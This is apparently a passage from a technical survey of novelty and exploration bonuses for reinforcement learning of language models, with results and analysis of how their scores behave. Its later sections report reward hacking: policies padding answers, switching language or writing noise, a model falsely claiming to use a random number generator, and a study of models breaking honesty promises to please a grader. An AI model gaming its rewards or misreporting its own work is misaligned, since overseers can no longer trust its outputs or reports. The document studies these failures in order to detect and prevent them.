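They call $B$ a perplexity bonus, although it is the average surprisal under the current policy. The number $\kappa$ caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, $\alpha$ scales the surprisal, and $\omega_t$ sets the bonus's weight at training step $t$. With $\kappa = 3$ and $\omega_t = 1$, a correct answer with a task reward of 1 can receive a total reward of at most 1.33.

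The bonus's effect on wrong answers depends on how they are scored. If a wrong answer gets −1, the bonus might raise an improbable one to −0.7 and a confident one to −0.9, so training moves the policy away from confident mistakes fastest. If a wrong answer gets 0, the cap is also 0 and there is no bonus. The bonus also has no effect when rewards are 1 and −1 and every answer in a group reaches the cap, because all the answers then get the same bonus and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean.

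Dai and colleagues also built a version for PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the reward still to come from a partial answer. They gave this network several output heads and trained each on a different random part of the data. The heads' estimates should differ most on text unlike what the policy has written so far, so the bonus is the standard deviation of those estimates. Under simplifying assumptions, it behaves like the elliptical bonus described earlier.

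They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 problems. The surprisal bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, pass@16 rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, a gain of about two problems. Sixteen value heads raised PPO's average accuracy from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two heads gave almost no gain.

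The gain depended on reducing the bonus during training. With a constant bonus weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. Two schedules that reduced the weight gradually gave 48.7% and 49.7%, and one that held it high before cutting it abruptly gave 50.6%. The headline result is the best of these four schedules on the same tests, so it probably overstates the benefit a little.

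In *DiPO*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran Curiosity-Driven Exploration as a baseline for their method. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. DAPO refines GRPO and, among other changes, skips groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Curiosity-Driven Exploration | DiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.9% | 49.4% | 49.1% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.4% | 54.8% |
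| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% | 42.7% | 41.5% | 43.6% |

Compared with GRPO, the curiosity bonus lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points on average across the three models. The team was promoting a rival method, and these figures measure average accuracy, whereas exploration should help most at pass@k. Even so, this team did not reproduce the original gain of 2.4 points on the same 4-billion-parameter model.

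DiPO acts only on groups where all the answers are right or all are wrong. It rewards the most surprising answer in some all-wrong groups and withholds the reward from the most surprising answer in some all-correct groups. It therefore treats surprising correct answers in the opposite way to Dai and colleagues' method, yet it scored higher on all three models. Their gain of a point or two in accuracy is thus weak evidence that rewarding unusual correct solutions helped.

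### Novelty in the model's hidden states

Tuyls and colleagues add their elliptical bonus to the reward of every answer, including wrong ones. When a whole group is wrong, the policy therefore moves towards its most unusual attempts, which gives it some direction on problems it can't yet solve. The risk is that the most unusual attempts are incoherent. (Punjwani and Goldblum found that a direct bonus lowered accuracy, which is why they trained a separate explorer, a method covered later.)

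Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured pass@k up to 256 samples. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 samples as the GRPO model did in 256. The reward from *Rewarding the Unlikely* was slightly better up to 64 samples and worse beyond that. Ordinary GRPO fell below the untrained model's pass rate at large $k$, while the bonus matched or improved on it.

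Keeping that pass rate is useful, but it means the model has retained old solutions and may not have found new ones. As further evidence of novelty, the researchers sampled one answer per problem on the MATH test and measured its probability under the untrained model. GRPO's answers were more probable than the untrained model's own, and answers from the model trained with the bonus were less probable. A familiar solution in unfamiliar words would also be less probable, so the cases where pass@256 rose above the untrained model's are more convincing evidence.

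Because the bonus slows each training step, a fair comparison would give GRPO about 37% more steps. The extra steps probably wouldn't close the gap at large $k$, since training on correctness alone reduces variety. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model trained this way did worse overall after 700 steps than after 100.

### ExTra and the placement of the bonus

ExTra, by Hu and colleagues, pays for novelty only when an answer is correct. It compares the answer's embedding $z$ with a set $\Phi(x)$, which holds the six most recent correct answers to the same problem and the other correct answers in the group:

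$$b = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,\Big(1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi(x)} \cos(z, z')\Big)$$

This is the nearest-neighbour distance with a quality gate, a rule that withholds the bonus from answers that fail a test. ExTra adds it after GRPO has normalised the task reward:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + \gamma\, b_i$$

The placement matters because normalisation can magnify small differences in novelty. The table gives each answer's advantage in two groups of six answers, with $\gamma = 1$. In the mixed group, four correct answers have a novelty of 0.10, one correct answer has 0.40, and the last answer is wrong. In the other group, all six answers are correct, five with a novelty of 0.10 and one with 0.13.

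| Answer | No bonus | Bonus before normalisation | Bonus after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group: ordinary correct | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Mixed group: unusual correct | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Mixed group: wrong | −2.24 | −2.17 | −2.24 |
| All correct: ordinary | 0 | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| All correct: slightly unusual | 0 | 2.24 | 0.13 |

Adding the bonus before the division weakens the reward for ordinary correct answers in the mixed group, even though they also earned a bonus. In the all-correct group, it turns a novelty difference of 0.03 into an advantage gap of 2.7, and training pushes the policy away from five correct answers. Reducing $\gamma$ doesn't shrink this gap, because the division cancels $\gamma$. Adding the bonus after the division leaves the gap at 0.03.

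A drawback of adding the bonus after normalisation is that advantages no longer average zero within a group. A constant added to every advantage cancels out over many samples, but it makes individual updates noisier. In groups with both correct and incorrect answers, only the correct ones get the bonus, so it also strengthens the ordinary reward for being right. Hu and colleagues justify their choice with algebra and don't report a training run with the bonus added before normalisation.

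ExTra's second technique, regeneration, applies when all of the policy's answers to a problem are wrong. It selects a partial solution that the policy wrote with relatively little uncertainty and has the policy continue from there. The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 250 steps, and the results are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
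| Novelty only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Regeneration only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Both, $\gamma = 1$ | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Both, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Both, $\gamma = 5$ | 41.6% | 60.9% |
| Both, n-gram novelty | 51.0% | 68.2% |
| Both, surprise under the policy | 49.4% | 67.9% |

Novelty alone adds about 4 points to both measures. The useful range of weights is narrow, since halving $\gamma$ loses most of the gain in pass@1 and multiplying it by five makes the model perform well below GRPO. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method added only 1.0 point at pass@1 and 2.6 at pass@16.

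Some of the gain may come from the stronger reward for correctness. To test this, a builder could give every correct answer the same bonus, set to the average novelty, and see how much improvement remains. The n-gram version nearly matches the embedding version at pass@1 but is 5 points behind at pass@16. This is a hint that the stronger reward doesn't explain the whole gain, because the kind of novelty also seems to matter.

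The pass@16 results also suggest that the model did more than reword its answers. On AIME 2024, pass@16 rose by 20 points, or six more problems out of 30, though the untrained model might have solved some of those six with several hundred samples. The direct measures of variety are less informative. Word overlap between answers, measured by Self-BLEU, fell only from 82.8 to 80.6 on a scale of 100. The spread of the answers' embeddings rose more clearly, but the researchers measured it with the same family of embedding model used to compute the reward.

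ExTra sampled 136,000 prompts over the run, close to GRPO's 128,000, so extra sampling is an unlikely explanation. DAPO sampled 392,000 and reached only 63.6% at pass@16. However, calculating embedding novelty added about 200 seconds to each training step, and GRPO did not train for extra steps to match that time.

ExTra's success with embeddings seems to conflict with a preliminary experiment by Dai and colleagues. They divided an embedding space into regions and tried to reward responses in rarely visited ones, but most responses landed in the same or neighbouring regions. Dividing the space loses small distances between responses that ExTra's continuous score keeps, which may explain the different results.

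SetPO, the set-diversity method of Li and colleagues, also adds its term after normalisation, but without a correctness gate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised GRPO's average pass@1 on six tests from 47.2% to 52.8%. DAPO reached 51.7% with no diversity term, so better optimisation achieved most of SetPO's gain over GRPO. Adding SetPO to DAPO raised the average to 53.8%.

### Surprise under the starting model

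Maniparambil and colleagues turn their top-100 surprisal score $s$, computed with the frozen model from the start of reinforcement learning, into a bonus. They standardise the scores among the correct answers to a problem and add a small part of the result to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{base}} + 0.1 \times \text{clip}\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sigma},\ -2,\ 2\right)\ \text{for correct answers}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores. Wrong answers keep their base reward. The researchers say that clipping limits the bonus to 20% of the maximum base reward, which keeps it from dominating.

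That limit does not hold in every group, because they add the bonus before calculating advantages with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that normalises rewards in the same way. When all the answers in a group are correct and have the same base reward, the factor of 0.1 cancels, as $\gamma$ did in the example above. Standardising also discards the size of the difference between scores. When only two answers are correct, one gets about +0.1 and the other about −0.1, whether their scores are far apart or nearly equal.

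The experiment tested whether skills learned on puzzles would transfer to mathematics. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to imitate correct solutions to logic puzzles, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles alone. OlymMATH-Hard is a set of 100 olympiad problems.

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | OlymMATH-Easy, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
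| Original model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23.0% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| GSPO | 2.8% | 29.0% | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| GSPO with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 71.0% | 76.7% |

The 7-point gain on the hard set is the main result, but it depends on few successes. Of the problems that only one model solved, the model with the bonus solved 16 and the other solved 9. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. On those 16 problems, the model with the bonus succeeded in only 24 of 512 attempts. A problem that a model solves 3% of the time has a 62% chance of being solved at least once in 32 attempts, so the model could easily have failed to solve some of the 16.

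The two runs had the same data, number of steps and computing budget, so extra training does not explain the gap. However, average accuracy on the four kinds of training puzzle was lower with the bonus, at about 57% compared with 64% without it at the reported checkpoints.

To see whether the solutions were new, Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label reasoning steps. On the hard set, ordinary GSPO reduced backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08 times per answer, and adding the bonus brought it back to 0.41. Tentative ideas fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer and recovered to 1.2 with the bonus. But only 3 of the 24 successful answers contained the combination of tentative ideas and backtracking that the researchers looked for, so the return of these behaviors can't explain most of the new successes.

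Two of their examples show that a "new" solution can be a new method or just a correction to the final step. One problem asks for the minimum of an expression in three variables. The GSPO model often answered 480, a lower bound that the expression never reaches. The model with the bonus first tried setting the variables equal, found that this gave no minimum, and solved a different set of equations to get the right answer. In the other example, both models did the same geometry and found the same angle between two vectors, but the model with the bonus then applied the convention that the angle between two lines is the acute one.

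The researchers chose the surprisal bonus after smaller pilot runs with two puzzles and shorter answers. In those runs, it tied at 28% on the hard set with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many next tokens. The entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the surprisal run stayed stable through step 20. Two other variants, which used entropy to adjust the advantages, reached 17% and 14%, below the model's 23% before reinforcement learning.

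Entropy may be a less precise signal because it depends on the whole distribution at each step, not on the token the policy picks, so it can't distinguish a confident mistake from any other token drawn from the same distribution. But the pilots don't show that the surprisal bonus beats entropy at full scale, and the reported comparison has no small-scale run without a bonus. The 28% is also slightly below the 29% that full-scale GSPO reached with no bonus.

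### Rewarding unusual final answers

The bonuses so far reward an unusual path to an answer. Song and colleagues reward an unusual final answer, which avoids the problem of rewording because 12 is the same answer however the policy reaches it. Even with many samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, so a program can simply count them. If the policy has given answer $a$ to problem $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

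$$b(x,a) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right).$$

The policy could get this bonus by writing a random number at the end of its usual reasoning. To prevent that, the researchers apply the update only to the reasoning before the final answer. As in ExTra, they add the bonus after normalising the task reward.

This simple version solved more of the training problems than GRPO but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it makes the policy return to wrong answers too often, since one check is enough to rule out a wrong answer. They then subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive the first three times an answer appears, zero the fourth time and negative after that. They switch the bonus off when a whole group is correct, because otherwise it would penalise the policy for repeating the right answer.

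They ran each experiment three times, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. In most settings, the version with the constant had the best pass@k at every $k$ from 1 to 32. It also solved more training problems than GRPO with the same number of samples. Each problem counts only the first time the policy answers it correctly, so rewording can't explain the increase.

A bonus based on past answers does not guarantee variety within a group, because a policy could earn the full bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times. The researchers therefore also tested a penalty for repeating an answer within the group. With this penalty, the policy solved fewer training problems than with the historical bonus, but the finished models usually had higher pass@k at large $k$. On unsolved problems, the policy averaged 5.4 distinct answers in eight with the penalty, compared with 4.8 for GRPO. Rewarding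 unique answers instead of penalising repeats made no meaningful difference.

A path bonus with a correctness gate, such as ExTra's, can encourage a second method for a solved problem but has no effect when every attempt fails. An answer bonus can steer the policy away from wrong answers it has already tried, but it doesn't distinguish between methods that reach the same correct answer. It also needs a small set of possible answers, so it doesn't apply directly to proofs or programs. DARLING's classifier, which also improved pass@k in mathematics, doesn't need such a set.

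### Rewarding pass@k directly

If the goal is a higher pass@k, a builder can train on that measure without defining novelty at all. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, credit an answer with how much it improves the best result among $K$ samples. When answers are simply right or wrong and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, a correct answer earns credit only if the other $K-1$ samples fail, so its expected credit is

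$$(1-p)^{K-1}.$$

For $K = 8$, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.70 on a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, but only 0.008 on one that it solves half the time. This shifts training toward problems that the policy rarely solves. The method then subtracts a baseline so that the advantages in each group average exactly zero. Compared with an earlier method for the same objective, it raised average pass@256 on five mathematics tests by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It also outperformed GRPO and an entropy-based method.

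*CoRPO* (2025) describes an even simpler alternative from earlier research, which penalises wrong answers without reinforcing correct ones. This improved pass@k at every $k$, while reinforcing only the correct answers reduced diversity. Both alternatives belong in any test of a novelty bonus because they need no embedding model or scale for novelty. Neither helps when every sample fails in the same way, and neither distinguishes a second method from a copy of the first, so a novelty bonus can add the most in those cases.

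## How the optimiser games these scores

Most possible strings of tokens mean nothing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ strings of ten tokens. If fluent English leaves about 20 sensible choices for each token, only about $10^{13}$ of those strings read as English. Nearly every text that is improbable, or far from existing texts, is therefore noise, and a score that rewards only distance is highest for noise. Training can drift towards noise whenever a slightly noisier answer scores a little higher than the others in its group.

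### Surprise against the KL penalty

A KL penalty works against this drift, and the earlier formula for the optimal policy shows how strong the penalty has to be. Let the reward be $a$ times a response's surprisal under the reference model, and let $b$ be the weight of the KL penalty (the $\beta$ of the earlier formula). Substituting this reward gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{a}{b}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1-a/b}.$$

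When $a$ is smaller than $b$, the optimal policy flattens the reference distribution, but the most common answer stays the most common. When $a$ equals $b$, every answer is equally likely. When $a$ is larger than $b$, the exponent is negative, so the answers that were least likely under the reference distribution become the most likely.

A builder can instead reward surprisal under the policy itself, which amounts to an entropy bonus. The optimal policy is then

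$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,b/(a+b)}.$$

This exponent lies between 0 and 1, so an entropy bonus never reverses the order. The table shows the results of both formulas, with $b = 0.1$, for a prompt that has three possible answers.

| Reward | Exponent | Common answer | Uncommon answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
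| Reference surprisal, $a = 0.05$ | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Reference surprisal, $a = 0.15$ | −0.5 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Policy's own surprisal, $a = 0.15$ | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The second row looks like a good result because the example has only three answers, whereas a real vocabulary contains far more bad tokens. Suppose that at every step 20 sensible tokens share a probability of 0.999 and 100,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.001. At an exponent of 0.75, nonsense makes up 4.5% of the tokens, enough to spoil about a third of ten-token answers. At 0.5 it makes up 69%, although each sensible token is still far more likely than any single nonsense token. The entropy bonus in the last row has an exponent of 0.4, which would give 91% nonsense. A policy can therefore produce mostly nonsense long before the order of the probabilities reverses.

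### How length and normalisation change the result

Many builders average surprisal over the $T$ tokens of a response, while the KL penalty still grows with the total. The exponent then depends on length and becomes $1 - a/(bT)$. The CoVO experiments with a KL penalty used an originality weight of 1 and a KL weight of 0.05. If originality were the whole reward and nothing rescaled it, the probability ranking would reverse for responses shorter than 20 tokens, roughly the length of a haiku. A 200-token response would have an exponent of 0.9. Averaging removes the incentive to write at length but leaves the KL penalty too weak to deter short nonsense.

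GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the builder's choice of $a$. If only surprise varies within a group, its effective weight is one over the standard deviation of surprisal. With a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, that weight is 10, whether the builder set $a$ to 0.05 or 0.15. The division limits the effect of a single extreme answer, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, but training can repeat that effect at every step.

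Without a KL penalty, $b$ is zero and the optimal policy writes only the highest-scoring string, however small $a$ is. Builders then depend on the other rewards, and on training stopping before the policy reaches that optimum. The DARLING and CoVO failures described next came from runs without a KL penalty.

### Padding in mathematics answers

Li and colleagues tested whether DARLING needed its classifier by instead measuring an answer's diversity as the share of its four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer in the group. They still multiplied diversity by the task reward, so a wrong answer to a mathematics problem received no reward.

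The policy often raised this score by writing in another language or by reflecting on the problem's difficulty. In the published example, it gives its final answer and then adds new headings, with text about the tough part of the problem, lessons learned, similar problems to expect, and a prediction of its own difficulty rating for the question.

These additions don't affect the correctness check, because the program checks only the final answer. Suppose a solution has 200 four-word sequences, of which 40 are unique in the group, for a score of 0.20. Adding 200 more unique sequences raises the score to 0.60 without changing the mathematics. If seven padded correct answers score 0.60 and one concise correct answer scores 0.20, the group's average is 0.55, so the concise answer gets a negative advantage.

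The results are averages over four competition tests for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Correctness × four-word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Correctness × classifier | 26.9% | 61.0% |

Pass@1 fell by 0.9 points, which could be ordinary variation between training runs, and pass@128 rose slightly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the gaming. Li and colleagues found it by reading the answers.

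The same reward caused less trouble in open-ended writing. Automatic judges rated its answers about as highly as the classifier's, and it produced 3.59 distinct answers in ten, compared with 2.28 for quality-only training with the same normalisation and 5.49 for the classifier. One likely reason is that the reward model for writing reads the whole answer, including any padding. The writing runs also had a small KL penalty.

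Counting four-word sequences was also a poor way to monitor variety. Ordinary GRPO cut the writing model's number of distinct answers by more than half but lowered its length-normalised count of distinct four-word sequences only from 93.9% to 92.8%. The model trained on four-word sequences scored 95.6% on this measure, slightly below the 96.0% of the model trained with the classifier.

### Failures under CoVO

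Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that a policy can exploit either part of the CoVO score, value or originality. Meaningless text maximises originality, and repeating the request maximises value. They saw a few such failures when CoVO was the only training target.

In the poetry experiment, the Llama model trained without a KL penalty sometimes just used words associated with the requested tone. Once it answered only "a poem", which earned one of the highest scores. The value term measures how well the scoring model can predict an instruction that ends in "poem of high, award winning quality", so naming the form probably helped. A two-word response also has little ordinary text to lower its average surprisal.

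The originality term also failed, because it doesn't distinguish lines that are unlikely because of their ideas from lines that are unlikely because of their broken grammar. Among the trained model's responses to the training requests, the highest scorer on this term was a dark ballad that begins "a little silver is / an awful way", with 2.15. The untrained model's most original poem by the same measure scored 2.42 and makes sense: "if your dreams / cannot comfort you, / why not try reality?"

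Franceschelli and Musolesi also checked poems for noisy text. Among 125 poems in styles and tones outside the training requests, 5 contained noisy text before training, 12 after training on CoVO alone and 1 after training with the KL penalty. The rise from 5 to 12 could be chance, but the difference between 12 and 1 probably isn't. The average value and originality scores barely changed in any of these runs, so a plot of the average reward would not have shown the noise or the one-line exploits.

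The Llama model's number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench had doubled. When Franceschelli and Musolesi read the outputs, they found that CoVO had mainly affected their form. Many answers named the same things in differently structured sentences, though some contained new ideas. The benchmark's classifier is supposed to group rewordings together, but its judgements differ from people's on at least a fifth of pairs. Some of the extra answers it counted as distinct may therefore be rewordings.

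### Signs in the training logs

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a reward as a compressed version of what people want. The compressed reward gives the same score to answers that people would tell apart, such as a valid proof and a made-up one, and strong optimisation then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. How a model can game a novelty score depends on which differences the score counts but a reader would not.

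| Blind spot | Case | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ungrammatical poems under CoVO | A growing share of tokens that the reference model considers almost impossible |
| Language | Foreign text in mathematics answers under the four-word reward | A language detector flags more answers that don't match the prompt's language |
| Length | Remarks after the final answer in the same experiment | Longer answers, more tokens after the final answer, and novelty that rises with length within a group |
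| Topic | Possibly the role-play model whose diversity bonus came to dominate | Answers move away from their own prompt in embedding space, and some end up closer to another prompt |
| Rewording | CoVO answers that keep their content but change their form | The novelty score rises while the number of distinct ideas or final answers stays flat |

Scores with a relevance term have an additional weakness, which is copying the request. Its sign is growing word overlap between prompt and response.

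None of these signs proves gaming. Answers can get longer because the problems need more reasoning, or because of how the training loss averages over tokens. The original form of GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. Each token in a bad 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the correction that a token in a bad 100-token answer gets, so training discourages long failures less. Li and colleagues average over all the tokens in the group to avoid this bias. A builder who sees length rising should first check whether it also rises in a run without the novelty reward.

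Padding is especially easy when a reward counts features that the policy labels itself. In *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark each change of approach and each candidate answer in their reasoning, then rewarded the number of marks up to a limit. They report that the reward resists repeated marks, but by their formula, duplicate candidate answers still count towards one part of the reward, up to the limit. Logging the number of marks per distinct candidate answer could reveal this padding.

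The most general sign of gaming is a widening gap between the reward and a measure not used in training. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) produced such a gap with Sudoku grids in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a small classifier to recognise valid grids from a million examples, including 500 invalid grids that ended in 7 and were labelled as valid. The classifier classified 99.3% of test grids correctly, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7.

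With the classifier's score as the reward, about 85% of the generated grids soon ended in 7. The reward passed 0.8 out of 1, while the share of valid grids never reached 15%. A model that had only imitated the examples, errors included, got 74.7% right. The reward here came from labelled data, but a model can also exploit an unsupervised metric that has passed a correlation test, if the test included few of the cases the metric scores wrongly.

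Pang and colleagues found a similar pattern in machine translation. Their reward model scored each word and nearly always gave an ellipsis close to the maximum score. More than three quarters of the sampled translations eventually contained an ellipsis.

Average scores can hide gaming while it is still rare. Logs should record the novelty and quality scores separately and keep the highest-scoring answers from each stage, because exploits such as "a poem" appear among them first and a random sample could easily miss them.

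### When a fall in quality is an honest trade

A policy has gamed the score when the score goes up but people who compare the answers don't find them more varied or original. Lower quality doesn't always mean gaming, because ten different story ideas will usually include some that are weaker than the best one, and a user may still prefer them to ten copies of the best.

A builder can often distinguish real novelty from a gamed score by removing the suspicious feature and scoring the answers again. For the mathematics model, this means deleting everything after the final answer. If the padded answers then lose their advantage, it came from the padding. Translating all the answers into one language, or cutting them to the same length, similarly tests whether language or length raised the score. To detect rewording, a program can reduce each answer to its main idea and count the different ideas.

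Some gains in variety are only partly real. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter DARLING model answered 53 all four times when asked to pick a number from 1 to 100. After training, it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, which is a modest gain. It also added an explanation each time, but different explanations for the same number are not a real gain in variety. In three of the four explanations, the model falsely attributed its answer to a cryptographically strong random number generator, a tool it did not have in the experiment.

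Raising the sampling temperature makes any model's answers more varied without further training, but usually lowers their quality, so it is also a useful baseline for the trained model. Li and colleagues sampled each model at several temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2 and plotted the number of distinct answers against quality. DARLING did better on both measures than the untrained model and ordinary GRPO, so it added variety without the usual loss of quality. However, Li and colleagues measured quality with NoveltyBench's reward model, which they describe as vulnerable to reward hacking.

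Franceschelli and Musolesi note that Varshney proved in 2019 that Bayesian surprise has a mathematical limit when combined with a measure of quality. They suggest that this trade-off between surprise and quality may explain why CoVO's average scores hardly changed in training.

An example with ordinary surprisal shows why such a limit exists. Suppose a policy can write a river poem with a quality of 0.8 and a surprisal of 1 nat per token, a thief poem with a quality of 0.7 and 4 nats, or random words with a quality of 0 and 11.5 nats. If average quality must be at least 0.8, the policy can write only river poems. If the minimum is 0.7, it maximises surprise by writing only thief poems, which average 4 nats. At 0.6, the most surprising mixture is six thief poems for every string of random words, which averages 5.1 nats.

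The step from river to thief really does trade quality for surprise, but the next step only adds noise. Both look like the same kind of trade on a plot of average quality against average surprise. A builder therefore needs to look at how quality is spread across answers, especially how many are worthless.

Even with this limit, some policies can gain novelty without losing quality. A policy that alternates between river poems and random words averages 0.4 for quality and 6.25 nats of surprise. A policy that writes thief poems 60% of the time and random words otherwise does better on both, averaging 0.42 and 7.0 nats. DARLING's higher scores from the automatic judges suggest that ordinary training can also leave room to improve both quality and novelty.

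### The noisy television problem

Burda and colleagues wanted to avoid what exploration researchers call the "noisy TV problem", in which a program rewarded for wrong predictions gets stuck watching television static because it can't predict it. A language model rewarded for surprise can produce the noise itself by writing random text.

If the model picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, even a scoring model that has trained on such text for years will give them an average surprisal of 11.5 nats. Updating the scoring model during training therefore doesn't make this noise less rewarding.

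Random network distillation removes part of the problem, because its predictor can learn any input that appears often enough. But every random string is a new input, and the predictor can train on only a tiny fraction of them. Whether the bonus for noise fades depends on the predictor's input features. If an embedding model puts most gibberish in one small region, the predictor can learn that region and the bonus will fall. If it scatters gibberish widely, the bonus may stay high. The same applies to a bonus based on a memory of past embeddings.

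Before training the language model, a builder can test whether the bonus would keep rewarding random text. They train the predictor on several thousand random strings, or put those strings in the memory, and then score new random strings. If the scores stay high, the bonus has the noisy-TV problem, and the model can keep earning it by producing random text.

### Why short runs and small adapters can hide gaming

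Gamed answers can spread slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose one answer in 10,000 games the score, and each training update raises the odds of such an answer by 5%. After 100 updates, gamed answers make up 1.3% of the output, so a reader who looks at 20 answers will probably see none. After 200 updates, they make up 63%. Two runs with the same flawed reward can lead to opposite conclusions if they stop at different times.

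The published experiments differ greatly in length. Franceschelli and Musolesi trained with CoVO for one pass over 1,000 NoveltyBench prompts with four answers each, or about 4,000 answers. The DARLING settings list ten passes over 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, or 800,000 answers. The lack of widespread nonsense in the shorter CoVO runs is therefore weak evidence of what CoVO would produce in a run as long as DARLING's.

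Most of the CoVO experiments also trained a small adapter using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and adds a correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, which these experiments used, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

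A small adapter restricts how the policy can change, which may slow gaming but is unlikely to prevent it, because many exploits are simple habits. Adding a closing remark or switching to another language may require only a small change to the policy. The model that answered "a poem" was trained through an adapter.

Sampling settings can also hide noise. Franceschelli and Musolesi write that all sampling in their poetry experiment drew only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, but their table of training settings lists a top-k of 0, which normally means no limit. If the limit applied only to the test poems, it would have kept out rare tokens that training had made more likely. Builders should also test the model without such a limit.

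Pang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same pattern in traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose monitoring and a video game. More capable programs exploited flawed rewards more effectively and did worse at the intended task. Measures of capability included model size and number of training steps. In Lange's caption experiment, GRPO left most captions unchanged at ordinary learning rates, while higher rates produced the repeated "sorry".

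The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is a better guide than the number of training steps to how severely a run has tested a score, because it measures how far the policy has moved. If a pilot run ends 2 nats from the reference model and the full run will end 30 nats away, the pilot hasn't tested the score on most of the texts that the full run could reach.

### Whether gaming spreads to other scores

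A policy that has learned to game one score might become more likely to game others, especially if it has learned to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this tendency by training copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, broke a promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training a second model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The effect may not be general, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*,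 did not find it in Olmo 3. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Apollo Research set out to study novelty rewards. A model can also learn to pad answers for a higher four-word score without any idea of a grader, because training can reinforce the habit directly. A builder could test whether gaming spreads by training one model with a novelty reward that it can game and another without one, then giving both the same new task with a different flawed score.

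## Protecting quality and judging the finished model

Builders have five main ways to stop a policy from gaming a novelty score. Each leaves some exploits open, so most builders combine several.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gate | Novelty pay for answers that fail a test | Anything the test can't detect, such as padding after a correct answer |
| Cap on the bonus | One extreme answer that outweighs the rest | Exploits that earn the bonus up to the cap |
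| KL penalty | Text that the reference model would almost never write | Repetition of a few answers that the reference model finds likely |
| Explicit penalty | An exploit that someone has identified | Exploits that nobody has identified yet |
| Separate student model | Damage to the explorer that doesn't appear in its selected answers | Flaws in the selected answers |

### Gates and the quality models behind them

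*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a training run that rewarded the model with points for good reasoning behaviour plus points for a right answer. By step 1,302, the reward was still rising but accuracy was falling. The guide argues that changing the reward weights would only move the exploit elsewhere, because the behaviour would still earn points without a right answer. Its solution is a gate that awards points for behaviour only when the answer is correct.

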